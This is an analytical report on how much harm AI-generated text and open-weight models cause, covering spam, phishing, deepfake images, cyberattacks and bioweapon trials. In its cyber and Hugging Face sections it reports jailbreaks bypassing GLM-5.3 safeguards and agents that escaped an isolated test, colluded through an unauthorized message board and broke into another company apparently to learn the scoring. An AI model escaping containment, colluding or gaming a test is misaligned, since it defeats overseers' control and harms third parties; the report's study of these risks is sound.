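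Dolezal and colleagues sampled new websites over 33 months to test whether AI text had made the web worse. They checked whether months with more AI text also had more factual errors and found no significant link (the correlation was −0.19), although most of the American adults they surveyed believed errors had become more common. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 33 data points a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest decline in accuracy. AI-written sites did resemble each other more than human-written ones did, and their tone was much more cheerful.

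### Email and scams

The best figures on spam come from *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a study by the security company Barracuda with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They examined malicious and unwanted emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release, and used those emails to measure how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI writing. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a more targeted fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

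The collection contained only emails that Barracuda had caught, so the true share could be higher if AI helps spam slip past filters, as the researchers think it may. The same spammers may also be sending the same number of messages with better grammar, so the 51% does not mean that AI has doubled the amount of spam. This fits the finding that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were about as urgent as human-written ones. Some were rewordings of a single message that the senders were apparently testing against each other. Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, as saying that "this isn't something to panic over—yet".

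More recent figures count scams but don't show who or what wrote them. Muncaster (2026), in *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, reports that the internet company Akamai's detections of online scams doubled between July 2025 and June 2026 and passed six million in the second quarter of 2026. Better detection could explain part of that rise, and Akamai counted scams rather than victims.

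A field experiment gives a better idea of whether AI helps scammers deceive people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Some received a generic message. For others, a program searched the web for their email address, built a profile from the results and had a language model write a personalized message. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalized by AI and 24.2% for emails personalized by hand. Whether a person or a model wrote the generic emails made no real difference.

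AI prose alone therefore gained the attackers nothing, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument that writing was never the hard part of a scam. The gain came from cheap research on each target. A thousand personalized messages would cost $30, at the researchers' estimate of three cents an email, and bring about 100 clicks. A human scammer who wrote a thousand emails would get about 240 clicks but, at ten minutes each, would need more than 160 hours. Czybik and colleagues also cite a Barracuda study in which personalized attacks made up 0.1% of phishing emails but were linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is even roughly right, the huge volume of generic AI spam matters much less than a small number of tailored messages.

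KSL News' *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, however, reports that people in a Brigham Young University study were more likely to fall for AI-written scams than for human-written ones. Results probably depend on how much effort the human writers make. AI can also help detect phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a large test set without flagging any legitimate ones.

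The experiments show that AI can make targeted scams cheaper and more effective than generic ones. But they measured clicks in a training exercise, so they do not show how many more people have lost money because of AI.

### Music

Music streaming has the widest gap between how much AI material people upload and how much anyone hears. The French service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. On the busiest days of June 2026, they made up more than half of new uploads. But they accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer thinks up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. Deezer excludes faked plays from its royalty calculations, and in July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that people used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

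These are Deezer's own figures about its service, and they depend on a detector whose error rate is hard for outsiders to check. They are at least consistent with one another. Deezer tagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks during 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports that the total since the detector's launch had passed 42 million by October 2026. The difference, spread over the first nine and a half months of 2026, is about 100,000 tracks a day.

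Listeners do not always notice AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, while Deezer's data showed that 57% did have some. One song is enough to count toward the 57%, so this is compatible with AI music's tiny share of streams. The people who lose most from AI-generated music are probably the staff who filter it and any musicians whose royalties the fraud would otherwise reduce.

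### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Researchers can measure AI use in science more reliably than on the web, because papers come in standard formats and can be compared with large archives of older work. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested one proof and one passage of prose from each sampled paper on arXiv, where many scientists post their work before peer review. It used a detector built for mathematical writing and set to flag only one human text in 10,000. The detector flagged 0.008% of proofs in papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021. By August 2026, it flagged 17.6%. False positives can explain almost none of that, and the real share is likely higher because such a strict setting probably misses some AI text.

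An AI-written proof is plagiarism only if the author hides that AI wrote it, and a detector cannot tell whether the author disclosed this. Many of these proofs may also be correct. The number of papers that others have to read is a clearer problem. In October 2025 arXiv restricted review papers in computer science, which summarize other people's research and are easy to generate. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) calls this a notable departure from arXiv's open tradition. The bibliography of *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) lists a notice about AI-generated submissions from the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and a medical study of "dramatic increases in redundant publications".

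Reviewers use AI too. *MELD* (2026) compares recent reviews from ICLR, another large AI conference, with those from 2022. A randomly chosen review from 2023 had a 52.6% chance of scoring as more AI-like than a randomly chosen one from 2022, close to the 50% expected if nothing had changed. The chance rose to 69.1% for 2024 and 87.0% for 2025. These figures reflect how far reviews in general shifted toward the way AI writes, not the share of reviews that AI wrote. Some reviewers may have picked up the style without using a chatbot.

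*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) also found that AI text increased between 2022 and 2025 at both ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. Its detector picked out reviews that AI had written with very little human editing, so it would miss a review if the reviewer formed the judgments and had a chatbot polish the wording.

Machine-written reviews do not seem to worsen a paper's rating on average. *MELD* reports that average ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews differed by less than one percentile point in both 2024 and 2025. The flagged reviews could still be of lower quality, because a reviewer who has not read the paper may give it an ordinary score.

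### Student work

Cheating is the most familiar of these harms and is particularly hard to measure. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that in 2026 an economics professor at Brown University suspected most of his students had used AI on a take-home midterm. The average mark was 96, and 40 students had perfect scores. In earlier years the average was between 65 and 80, according to Stauffer (2026), *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating*. The jump is large enough to make widespread cheating likely, though an easier exam or more generous conditions would also raise marks. It doesn't show which students cheated, and it comes from one class at one university.

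Detectors are much less useful for judging whether a student used AI than for measuring a trend. A university that runs 50,000 honest essays through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag 500 of them. A researcher estimating the AI share of the web can correct the total for such errors, but that correction wouldn't help the university identify the 500 innocent students. The same problem arises outside universities. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

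Detectors disagree most about writing that people produce together with a chatbot, as many students do. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram and Binoculars on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with the help of current models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the texts, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Estimates of how many students use AI can therefore depend heavily on the detector.

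Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt as evidence. Official counts of misconduct cases therefore depend heavily on how many students confess or fail to explain their own work. A rise might mean that more students are cheating or that staff are questioning more of them.

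Whether cheating has reduced learning is a separate question. Wolfe (2026), in *Maryland campuses grapple with cheating as AI reshapes college life*, reports that some professors fear that relying on language models is harming students' ability to learn. The marks at Brown cannot confirm this. They suggest that the exam had stopped measuring what students knew, which harms employers and honest classmates, but the students may have known as much economics as those of earlier years. Testing this would require giving both groups the same supervised exam. Students who hand over all their practice to a machine probably learn less, but marks for unsupervised work cannot show how much less, which matters when comparing cheating with other harms.

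### Which models people use

The measurements above distinguish AI text from human text but don't break the AI text down by model. Editing can blur any traces a particular model leaves, and a detector may recognize some models better than others. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* used a detector trained only on reviews from a DeepSeek model, and it was not known how well the detector would work on reviews from ChatGPT or Gemini.

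Evidence about which models are used therefore has to come from users or the companies that run the models. Some of OpenAI's GPT-3 customers used it for spam, and the OECD described hackers using open models for the same purpose, but we can't tell from these cases what proportion of spam comes from each kind of model. Developers can monitor only closed models, so more of the known cases would involve closed models even if spammers used both kinds equally.

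Tests suggest that spammers could use either open or closed models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares 17,916 personalized scam emails from five models, three closed (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and two open (Gemma and LLaMA). More than 98% of GPT-4's emails met the test for persuasiveness, as did 96.3% of Gemma's. But Gemma made the sender seem credible in only 59.4% of its emails, compared with 77.8% for Claude. Scammers might prefer a closed model for quality, or an open one because no provider can close their account, but these figures don't show how many use each.

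The critics are probably right that students who use AI to write their homework mostly use closed models. Opening a chatbot in a browser takes seconds, while running a good model at home takes a fairly powerful computer and some skill, and students have little reason to bother when closed chatbots already write essays. The same reasoning applies to the roofing contractor's website. This is inferred from convenience, though, and a survey asking students which tools they used for work they handed in would be better evidence.

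The term "closed product" can mislead here, because a company can also control access to an open model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models but also runs a chatbot on its own servers. A student who gets an essay from that chatbot has used an open model, yet DeepSeek could see the request and refuse it, just as OpenAI could. The critics' argument depends on whether a company was running the model and could refuse requests. That was probably true for most student essays, but the evidence on scam email is too thin to say.

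## Which AI harms depend on weights being public?

To tell whether a harm depends on public weights, we have to compare the world as it is with one in which the weights had stayed private. Knowing which models people use is not enough, because a spammer who writes with a downloaded copy of Llama might have used ChatGPT if Meta had kept Llama private. Homework and most spam would be much the same in both worlds. The harm from fake sexual images would probably be different, and during 2026 the same has become true of cyberattacks. The published trials on biological weapons are too old to settle the question.

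### The marginal risk framework

The best-known method for making this comparison comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, in the Stanford HAI paper of February 2024 that criticized the evidence on pandemic pathogens. They adapted it from computer security, where analysts describe the attacker and the existing defenses before they estimate a danger. It has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
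2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People sent scam emails long before language models could write them.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as the ban on sexual images of children.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** This is the marginal risk, over and above closed models and older technology.
5. **Judge how easily society could defend itself.** Defenders adapt, and some of their new tools may run on open models too.
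6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An analysis might assume, for example, that models will improve slowly.

An open model that repeats a Wikipedia article on a virus adds no risk at the fourth step, even if the article is alarming. The analyst can also compare the open release with a closed release of the same model, but then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work. The authors warned against assuming that a closed release is safer.

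How much publishing a model's weights increases a harm depends on how often the closed model's safeguards prevent it. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model and its safeguards stop a fraction *b* of them, so that 1,000 × (1 − *b*) succeed. If the developer then publishes the weights and everyone switches to a copy without safeguards, all 1,000 succeed, so publication multiplies the number of successes by 1 / (1 − *b*). If the safeguards had stopped 5% of attempts, successes rise from 950 to 1,000, an increase of about 5%. If they had stopped 95%, successes rise from 50 to 1,000, a twentyfold increase. The increase would be smaller if some people lacked the skill or hardware to run the model, or if an equally capable open model were already available.

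Kapoor and his co-authors used the six steps to grade seven published studies, each on a different misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The four studies on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. The three on scams with cloned voices, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and sexual images of children contained at least some. So in early 2024, researchers had better evidence that open models added to fraud and sexual abuse than that they added to the catastrophic harms that advocates of limits stressed most.

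The authors noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models add risk. One study per misuse is also a small sample. Several of the authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which gave them some interest in finding the risk low. Their finding that open models add considerable risk for sexual images went against that interest.

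The framework covers deliberate misuse that people can already describe, so it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It does not compare the risks of publishing weights with the benefits. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, which the paper calls speculative. Many safety advocates fear those scenarios, so a low score on the six steps would not address their concern.

### Essays and bulk spam

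Students who cheat on essays and marketers who produce thousands of spam messages or web pages need no special resources. Before language models, students could already buy essays or borrow a friend's, and spammers could copy and paste. The defenses also predate language models: supervised exams, email filters, and search engines that push junk down the rankings. Filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it, as the Stanford HAI paper notes.

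Open models add almost nothing to essay cheating, because closed chatbots already write the essays. In the calculation above, *b* is close to zero, and a company could hardly raise it because cheats and tutors send the same requests. The same is true of spam. A shop that sells real vitamins and a spammer who sells fake ones can both ask for forty cheerful product descriptions. No filter on requests can separate them, because they differ in what they do with the text afterward.

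A company with a closed model can sometimes spot spammers from other clues, such as an account that produces thousands of near-identical messages. OpenAI caught some medical spammers who were using GPT-3. But honest advertising agencies also produce text in bulk, so monitoring probably stops only the more careless spammers. Monitoring does even less to stop cheating, since a student needs only one essay.

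Most of the defenses that would help against cheating are outside the model. An oral exam exposes a student who doesn't understand her essay, whether she got it from ChatGPT or from a copy of Qwen on her laptop. The main assumption here is that closed chatbots will keep writing essays for anyone who asks. If every company started refusing the most flagrant requests, determined cheats would move to open models, and cheating would depend on public weights a little more than it does now.

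Cost and traceability are the best reasons to think that open models matter for spam. SentinelOne's research team and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for publicly reachable computers that run open models through Ollama, a popular free program. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such machines in 130 countries, although a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Anyone who finds one can use its model without an account or a company watching, while the owner pays for the electricity. The researchers considered this a substantial advantage for spam, phishing and disinformation, which need large volumes of text.

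At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models they observed, according to Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

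Neither figure counts crimes, because the researchers mapped machines that attackers could use and explained what attackers might do with them. The OECD's summary went further than the study by describing hackers exploiting thousands of open models for scams and phishing. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published counts don't show how much. SentinelLABS notes that the big closed providers have reported criminals using their platforms for spam and phishing, so spammers could manage without public weights, although public weights make spam cheaper and harder to trace.

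### Sexual images of real people and of children

People who make fake sexual images usually target someone they know or a celebrity, and often share the results in Reddit or Telegram groups. They did this before modern AI. Some altered photographs by hand in Photoshop, and researchers reported in 2020 that a Telegram bot using an earlier technique had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Defenses at that time consisted mostly of removing images. The nonprofit Stop NCII, for example, helps platforms take down known images.

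People could train open image models further on photographs of a particular woman, and once somebody had shared the resulting model, anyone could use it without photo-editing skill. Developers of closed image models could block requests for sexual images of real people, but users of open models could easily get around such blocks. The Stanford HAI paper cites several real incidents and concludes that open models posed a considerable marginal risk. In this case, publishing the weights removed a safeguard that had been stopping many people from making such images.

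The added risk is hard to defend against because image models can run on a laptop or even a phone, and nobody can recall the copies. The authors thought that websites could still remove models built to make sexual images, and that platforms could remove the images. They doubted that new laws would reach people who share images anonymously or through encrypted messages. Their main uncertainty was about safeguards on future models, but even perfect safeguards would not stop people from misusing the old ones.

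The same reasoning applies to sexual images of children, but the existing defenses differ. Most countries already ban such images, and police forces have units to investigate them. The danger at the fourth step is that AI-made images could overwhelm those units. Officers would have less time to help real children because they would have to work out whether each image shows a real child in need of rescue.

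The Grok scandal of early 2026 is a hard test for this analysis because Grok's image model was closed. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and it did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children* (2026) that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and some of the three million may not have shown a real person who objected. Even if only a tenth did, Grok made three times as many such images in 11 days as the Telegram bot made in the 2020 case.

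This harm does not strictly need public weights, because a closed company can also supply a capable image model without working safeguards. xAI did so with Grok, which posted many of its edits as public replies under the original photographs. The 2024 analysis relied on safeguards that developers of closed models could enforce, but xAI did not enforce them. During that time, open image models added little to what any X user could do with a one-line request.

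But xAI was able to stop. In January it first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which drew more criticism, and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Outsiders could put pressure on the company responsible, and the company could change the product for every user at once. Neither is possible with the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have been downloading since 2022. Even a careless company would probably refuse to provide a model that makes explicit images of a particular classmate, so someone who wants one still has reason to use an open model.

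### Cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and his co-authors also applied the six steps to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. They concluded that open models posed little marginal risk, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with them. Attackers had long had fuzzers, tools that feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools first. A closed model would not have helped much with enforcement either, because security engineers and attackers may both ask it to find flaws in a piece of code. At the sixth step, the researchers stated that they assumed the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

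That assumption looks much weaker now. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It therefore now matters how soon open models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that they take four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

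The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from exercises for people with little security training to problems for experts. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

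Other testers have reached similar figures. CAISI, the American government's equivalent body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the next version, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The latest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held.

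A gap of several months gives the people who protect hospitals and banks some time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders at first. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

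The same report makes the strongest recent case that an open model adds to the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and was so worried about the result that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in, without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in their tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

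Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose the tests, and came out of them well, so independent results are stronger evidence. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular called this the best result it had seen from an open model. These findings support Anthropic's claim that the model's safeguards are weak. They give more moderate support to its claims about the model's abilities, since GLM-5.3 failed at ten of the 13 attacks.

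When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in published software, the model often reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes a planted flaw easier to find. This recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which uses known vulnerabilities, may therefore overstate how well it would find new ones. Irregular has seen closed models rely on recall too, so the problem does not necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models.

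Closed models' safeguards also fail in practice. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out almost all of a large espionage campaign, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first of its kind. But the campaign ran through Anthropic's servers, so the company could detect it and close the accounts. Z.ai would see nothing if someone ran the same campaign with a downloaded copy of its GLM-5.3. Open models may also save an attacker money. One long attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

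The main counterargument is that the attacks have not happened. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Blanco reports that Lambert took this to weaken the case for banning open models. It is evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but weaker evidence against a gradual increase in attacks, because a month is a short time for attackers to plan a serious intrusion and for victims to discover it, and victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used. Defenders also have the model, and may have used it to fix some of the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

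On this evidence, the 2024 conclusion that open models pose low marginal risk no longer holds for hacking in general. An open model now gives attackers abilities that companies with closed models try to restrict and can at least monitor. How much damage this has caused is unknown.

### Biological weapons

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access …?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) did more than any other study to start the argument about open models and pandemics. It describes a hackathon whose participants were asked to pretend to be malicious and find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They questioned both the version of Llama 2 that Meta had released and a version that the researchers had altered so that it would not refuse. Meta's version usually refused to answer, while the altered version gave some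 participants nearly all the key information they needed.

As critics noted, the experiment had no control group that had only internet access, so it could not measure marginal risk. In the Stanford HAI grading, it lacked four of the six steps: identifying the existing risk, providing evidence of added risk, assessing the ease of defense, and stating its uncertainties.

Gopal and colleagues can answer that their paper, as its title indicates, is about *future* models. They concluded that even strong safeguards will not survive publication, so releasing a later model with more dangerous knowledge would make that knowledge available to everyone. On this view, it hardly matters whether Llama 2 knew more than a search engine. The answer is reasonable but incomplete. The experiment did show that people can remove a published model's safeguards, and nothing since suggests that this has become difficult.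 But whether a later model gives more help than the internet is a separate question that can only be answered by comparing the two.

The RAND and OpenAI comparisons, which found no significant advantage, tested only access to information, which may not be the main obstacle. A person can read a complete protocol and still fail to keep cell cultures alive. If amateurs fail because they lack practical skill, the important experiment is one in which they have to do the lab work.

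*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material. The experiment ran from June to August 2025. A random half of the participants could use language models, while the others had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

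So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The results for single tasks are more informative, and they lean slightly the other way. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded and 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

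The trial cannot show what today's models would do. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. So in June 2026 anyone could download a model that was probably better than those in the trial, and developers have released stronger open models since. The hacking results can't replace a new trial, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. The trial also tested novices. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one difficult step might gain more from a model, or might gain nothing because they can already ask colleagues.

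Hong and colleagues asked whether a model gives real help, not how open models compare with closed ones. That question comes first because a model that gives no real help adds no risk, whether or not its weights are public. If a model did give real help, publishing its weights could matter a great deal. Biologists have honest reasons to ask about viruses, but a company can recognize a long series of questions about making one more contagious much more easily than a request for an essay, and far fewer people have a good reason to ask such questions. Estimates of how many people an open release might kill depend heavily on whether models give real help, which is still unanswered.

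### The break-in at Hugging Face

All the cases so far involve a person who wants to misuse a model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, without being told to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be isolated. According to Booz Allen, the agents discovered unknown vulnerabilities, escaped, and broke into another company's working network.

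METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated afterward. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI had never published these models' weights. It ran them on its own computers, where it could observe and stop them, but this did not protect Hugging Face. Private weights keep a model away from malicious users, but they don't prevent it from causing harm that no user encouraged. They do make such an episode easier to end, because OpenAI could shut its agents down. If thousands of people had been running the same agents at home, someone would have had to persuade each of them to shut theirs down.

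An open model then helped to analyze the attack. Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called this a clear example of how open models make cyber defense easier. There are practical reasons to think he is right about the benefit. The victim of a break-in can run an open model on its own machines, so it need not send records full of passwords to another company. The victim also needs help with malicious code, which a closed model may refuse to give because the request looks like an attacker's. But companies with closed models can give trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. And an open model's usefulness to one victim is weak evidence of how useful it would be to attackers.

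The table sorts the main harms by how far they depend on public weights, judged by the evidence up to December 2026.

| Harm | Dependence on public weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Essay cheating | Almost none | Closed chatbots write essays, and a cheat's request looks like an honest one |
| Bulk spam and junk articles | Slight | Closed products suffice, though open models are cheaper and harder to trace |
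| Scam and phishing emails | Slight to moderate | Closed companies refuse openly fraudulent requests and ban some users, but rewording a request often works |
| Sexual images of real adults | Strong while closed companies keep their safeguards | Open models can be tailored to one person; Grok produced images in bulk when its safeguards were lacking |
| Sexual images of children | Strong while closed companies keep their safeguards | The same, with an added burden on police |
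| Cyberattacks | Moderate and rising | Open models trail by months and run unmonitored, but attackers have also used closed ones |
| Biological weapons | Unknown, and strong if models give real help | The best trial found no significant benefit to novices, but it tested models from mid-2025 |
| Harm by AI agents that nobody instructed | None for the harm to occur | Closed agents broke into Hugging Face; open ones would be harder to shut down |

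## Do safety advocates single out open models?

Some safety advocates asked for limits on open models, mostly in 2023 and 2024, and many of them had future models in mind. By 2026 most safety groups were staying out of the debate, and the officials in Washington who talked about restrictions were worried mainly about China. A narrower version of the charge is still valid, because advocates have backed rules that are worded the same for every model but that developers of open models may be unable to follow.

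### The case for withholding some models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, and several other organizations, made the fullest early case for limits on open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They wrote that open release had so far done far more good than harm in most software and AI development. But they expected that the risks of releasing some models would soon outweigh the benefits, and they thought developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". They were concerned with extreme risks, such as new biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They mentioned scams, hate speech and bias as harms that models were already causing, but did not base their argument on them.

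Much of the argument is about why AI models differ from ordinary open-source software. When a program's code is public, many people can look for bugs, and someone usually writes a fix that other users install. Flaws in a model take longer to study and often have no simple fix. A criminal who finds a useful flaw also has good reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess a model before publishing it, including what others could make it do by fine-tuning. They suggested alternatives such as staged release and supervised access for researchers. They also said governments should enforce safety measures "when stakes are sufficiently high", through liability, licensing or fines. In a footnote, they wrote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and were not predicting how risky the next generation would be.

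This does single out open release, but only for models above a level of danger that the researchers did not specify. The reason is unrelated to essays or spam.

### 1a3orn's critique and the replies

1a3orn called this policy paper's biological evidence an illusion. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn proposed two tests for any evidence meant to justify a ban. First, the model has to supply information that people cannot easily find elsewhere, since stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia explains it. Second, the lack of that information has to be a real obstacle. Textbooks explain the physics of atomic bombs, but most people cannot build one because they cannot get refined uranium.

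1a3orn thought none of the sources Seger and colleagues cited passed these tests. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. But it published no data and said the effect was probably small at the time. In the most cited experiment in the literature, students with no scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and discussed ways to obtain them, but no control group tried to find the same information with a search engine.

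1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, might be paying for the conclusions it wanted, since it had supported the Centre for the Governance of AI and several of the groups the Centre cited. This part of the critique is weaker. Commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher made an argument 1a3orn relied on, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. 1a3orn later made the essay's ending more tentative.

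One of Seger's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had presented it. Another reader quoted the footnote about existing models. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that Seger and colleagues described the dangers of models at some unspecified date while recommending policies for now.

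A SecureBio researcher who co-wrote the hackathon study on pandemic influenza also replied. The team had considered adding a control group with only a search engine but decided against it, so the researcher agreed that the study did not show that current open models gave amateurs much help. But the researcher thought 1a3orn had misunderstood why models are useful, describing them as cheap tutors that can help a beginner check whether an experiment has worked. The researcher added that anyone sure that models would not help with bioweapons should also be willing to bet that they would do nothing for drug research. 1a3orn answered that closed chatbots also accept such innocent-sounding questions, so limits on open models would not stop a careful attacker from asking them.

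Seger and colleagues' conditional claim is reasonable, but they gave poor evidence that its condition would soon be met. Their vagueness about the condition also caused concern. One commenter thought supporters of open models were worried largely because they could not tell which future models the safety community would let anyone publish.

### Groups that wanted more

Others asked for limits more plainly. According to the discussion under 1a3orn's essay, Kevin Esvelt, the biologist behind the experiment with students, asked developers not to release the weights of future models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, more or less recommended against publishing models that pose biological risks. Best of AI's *Many AI safety orgs have tried to criminalize currently-existing open-source AI*, a summary of 1a3orn's later list, names the Center for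 AI Policy as well as the Center for AI Safety. It says that some proposals would have capped open models at their existing abilities.

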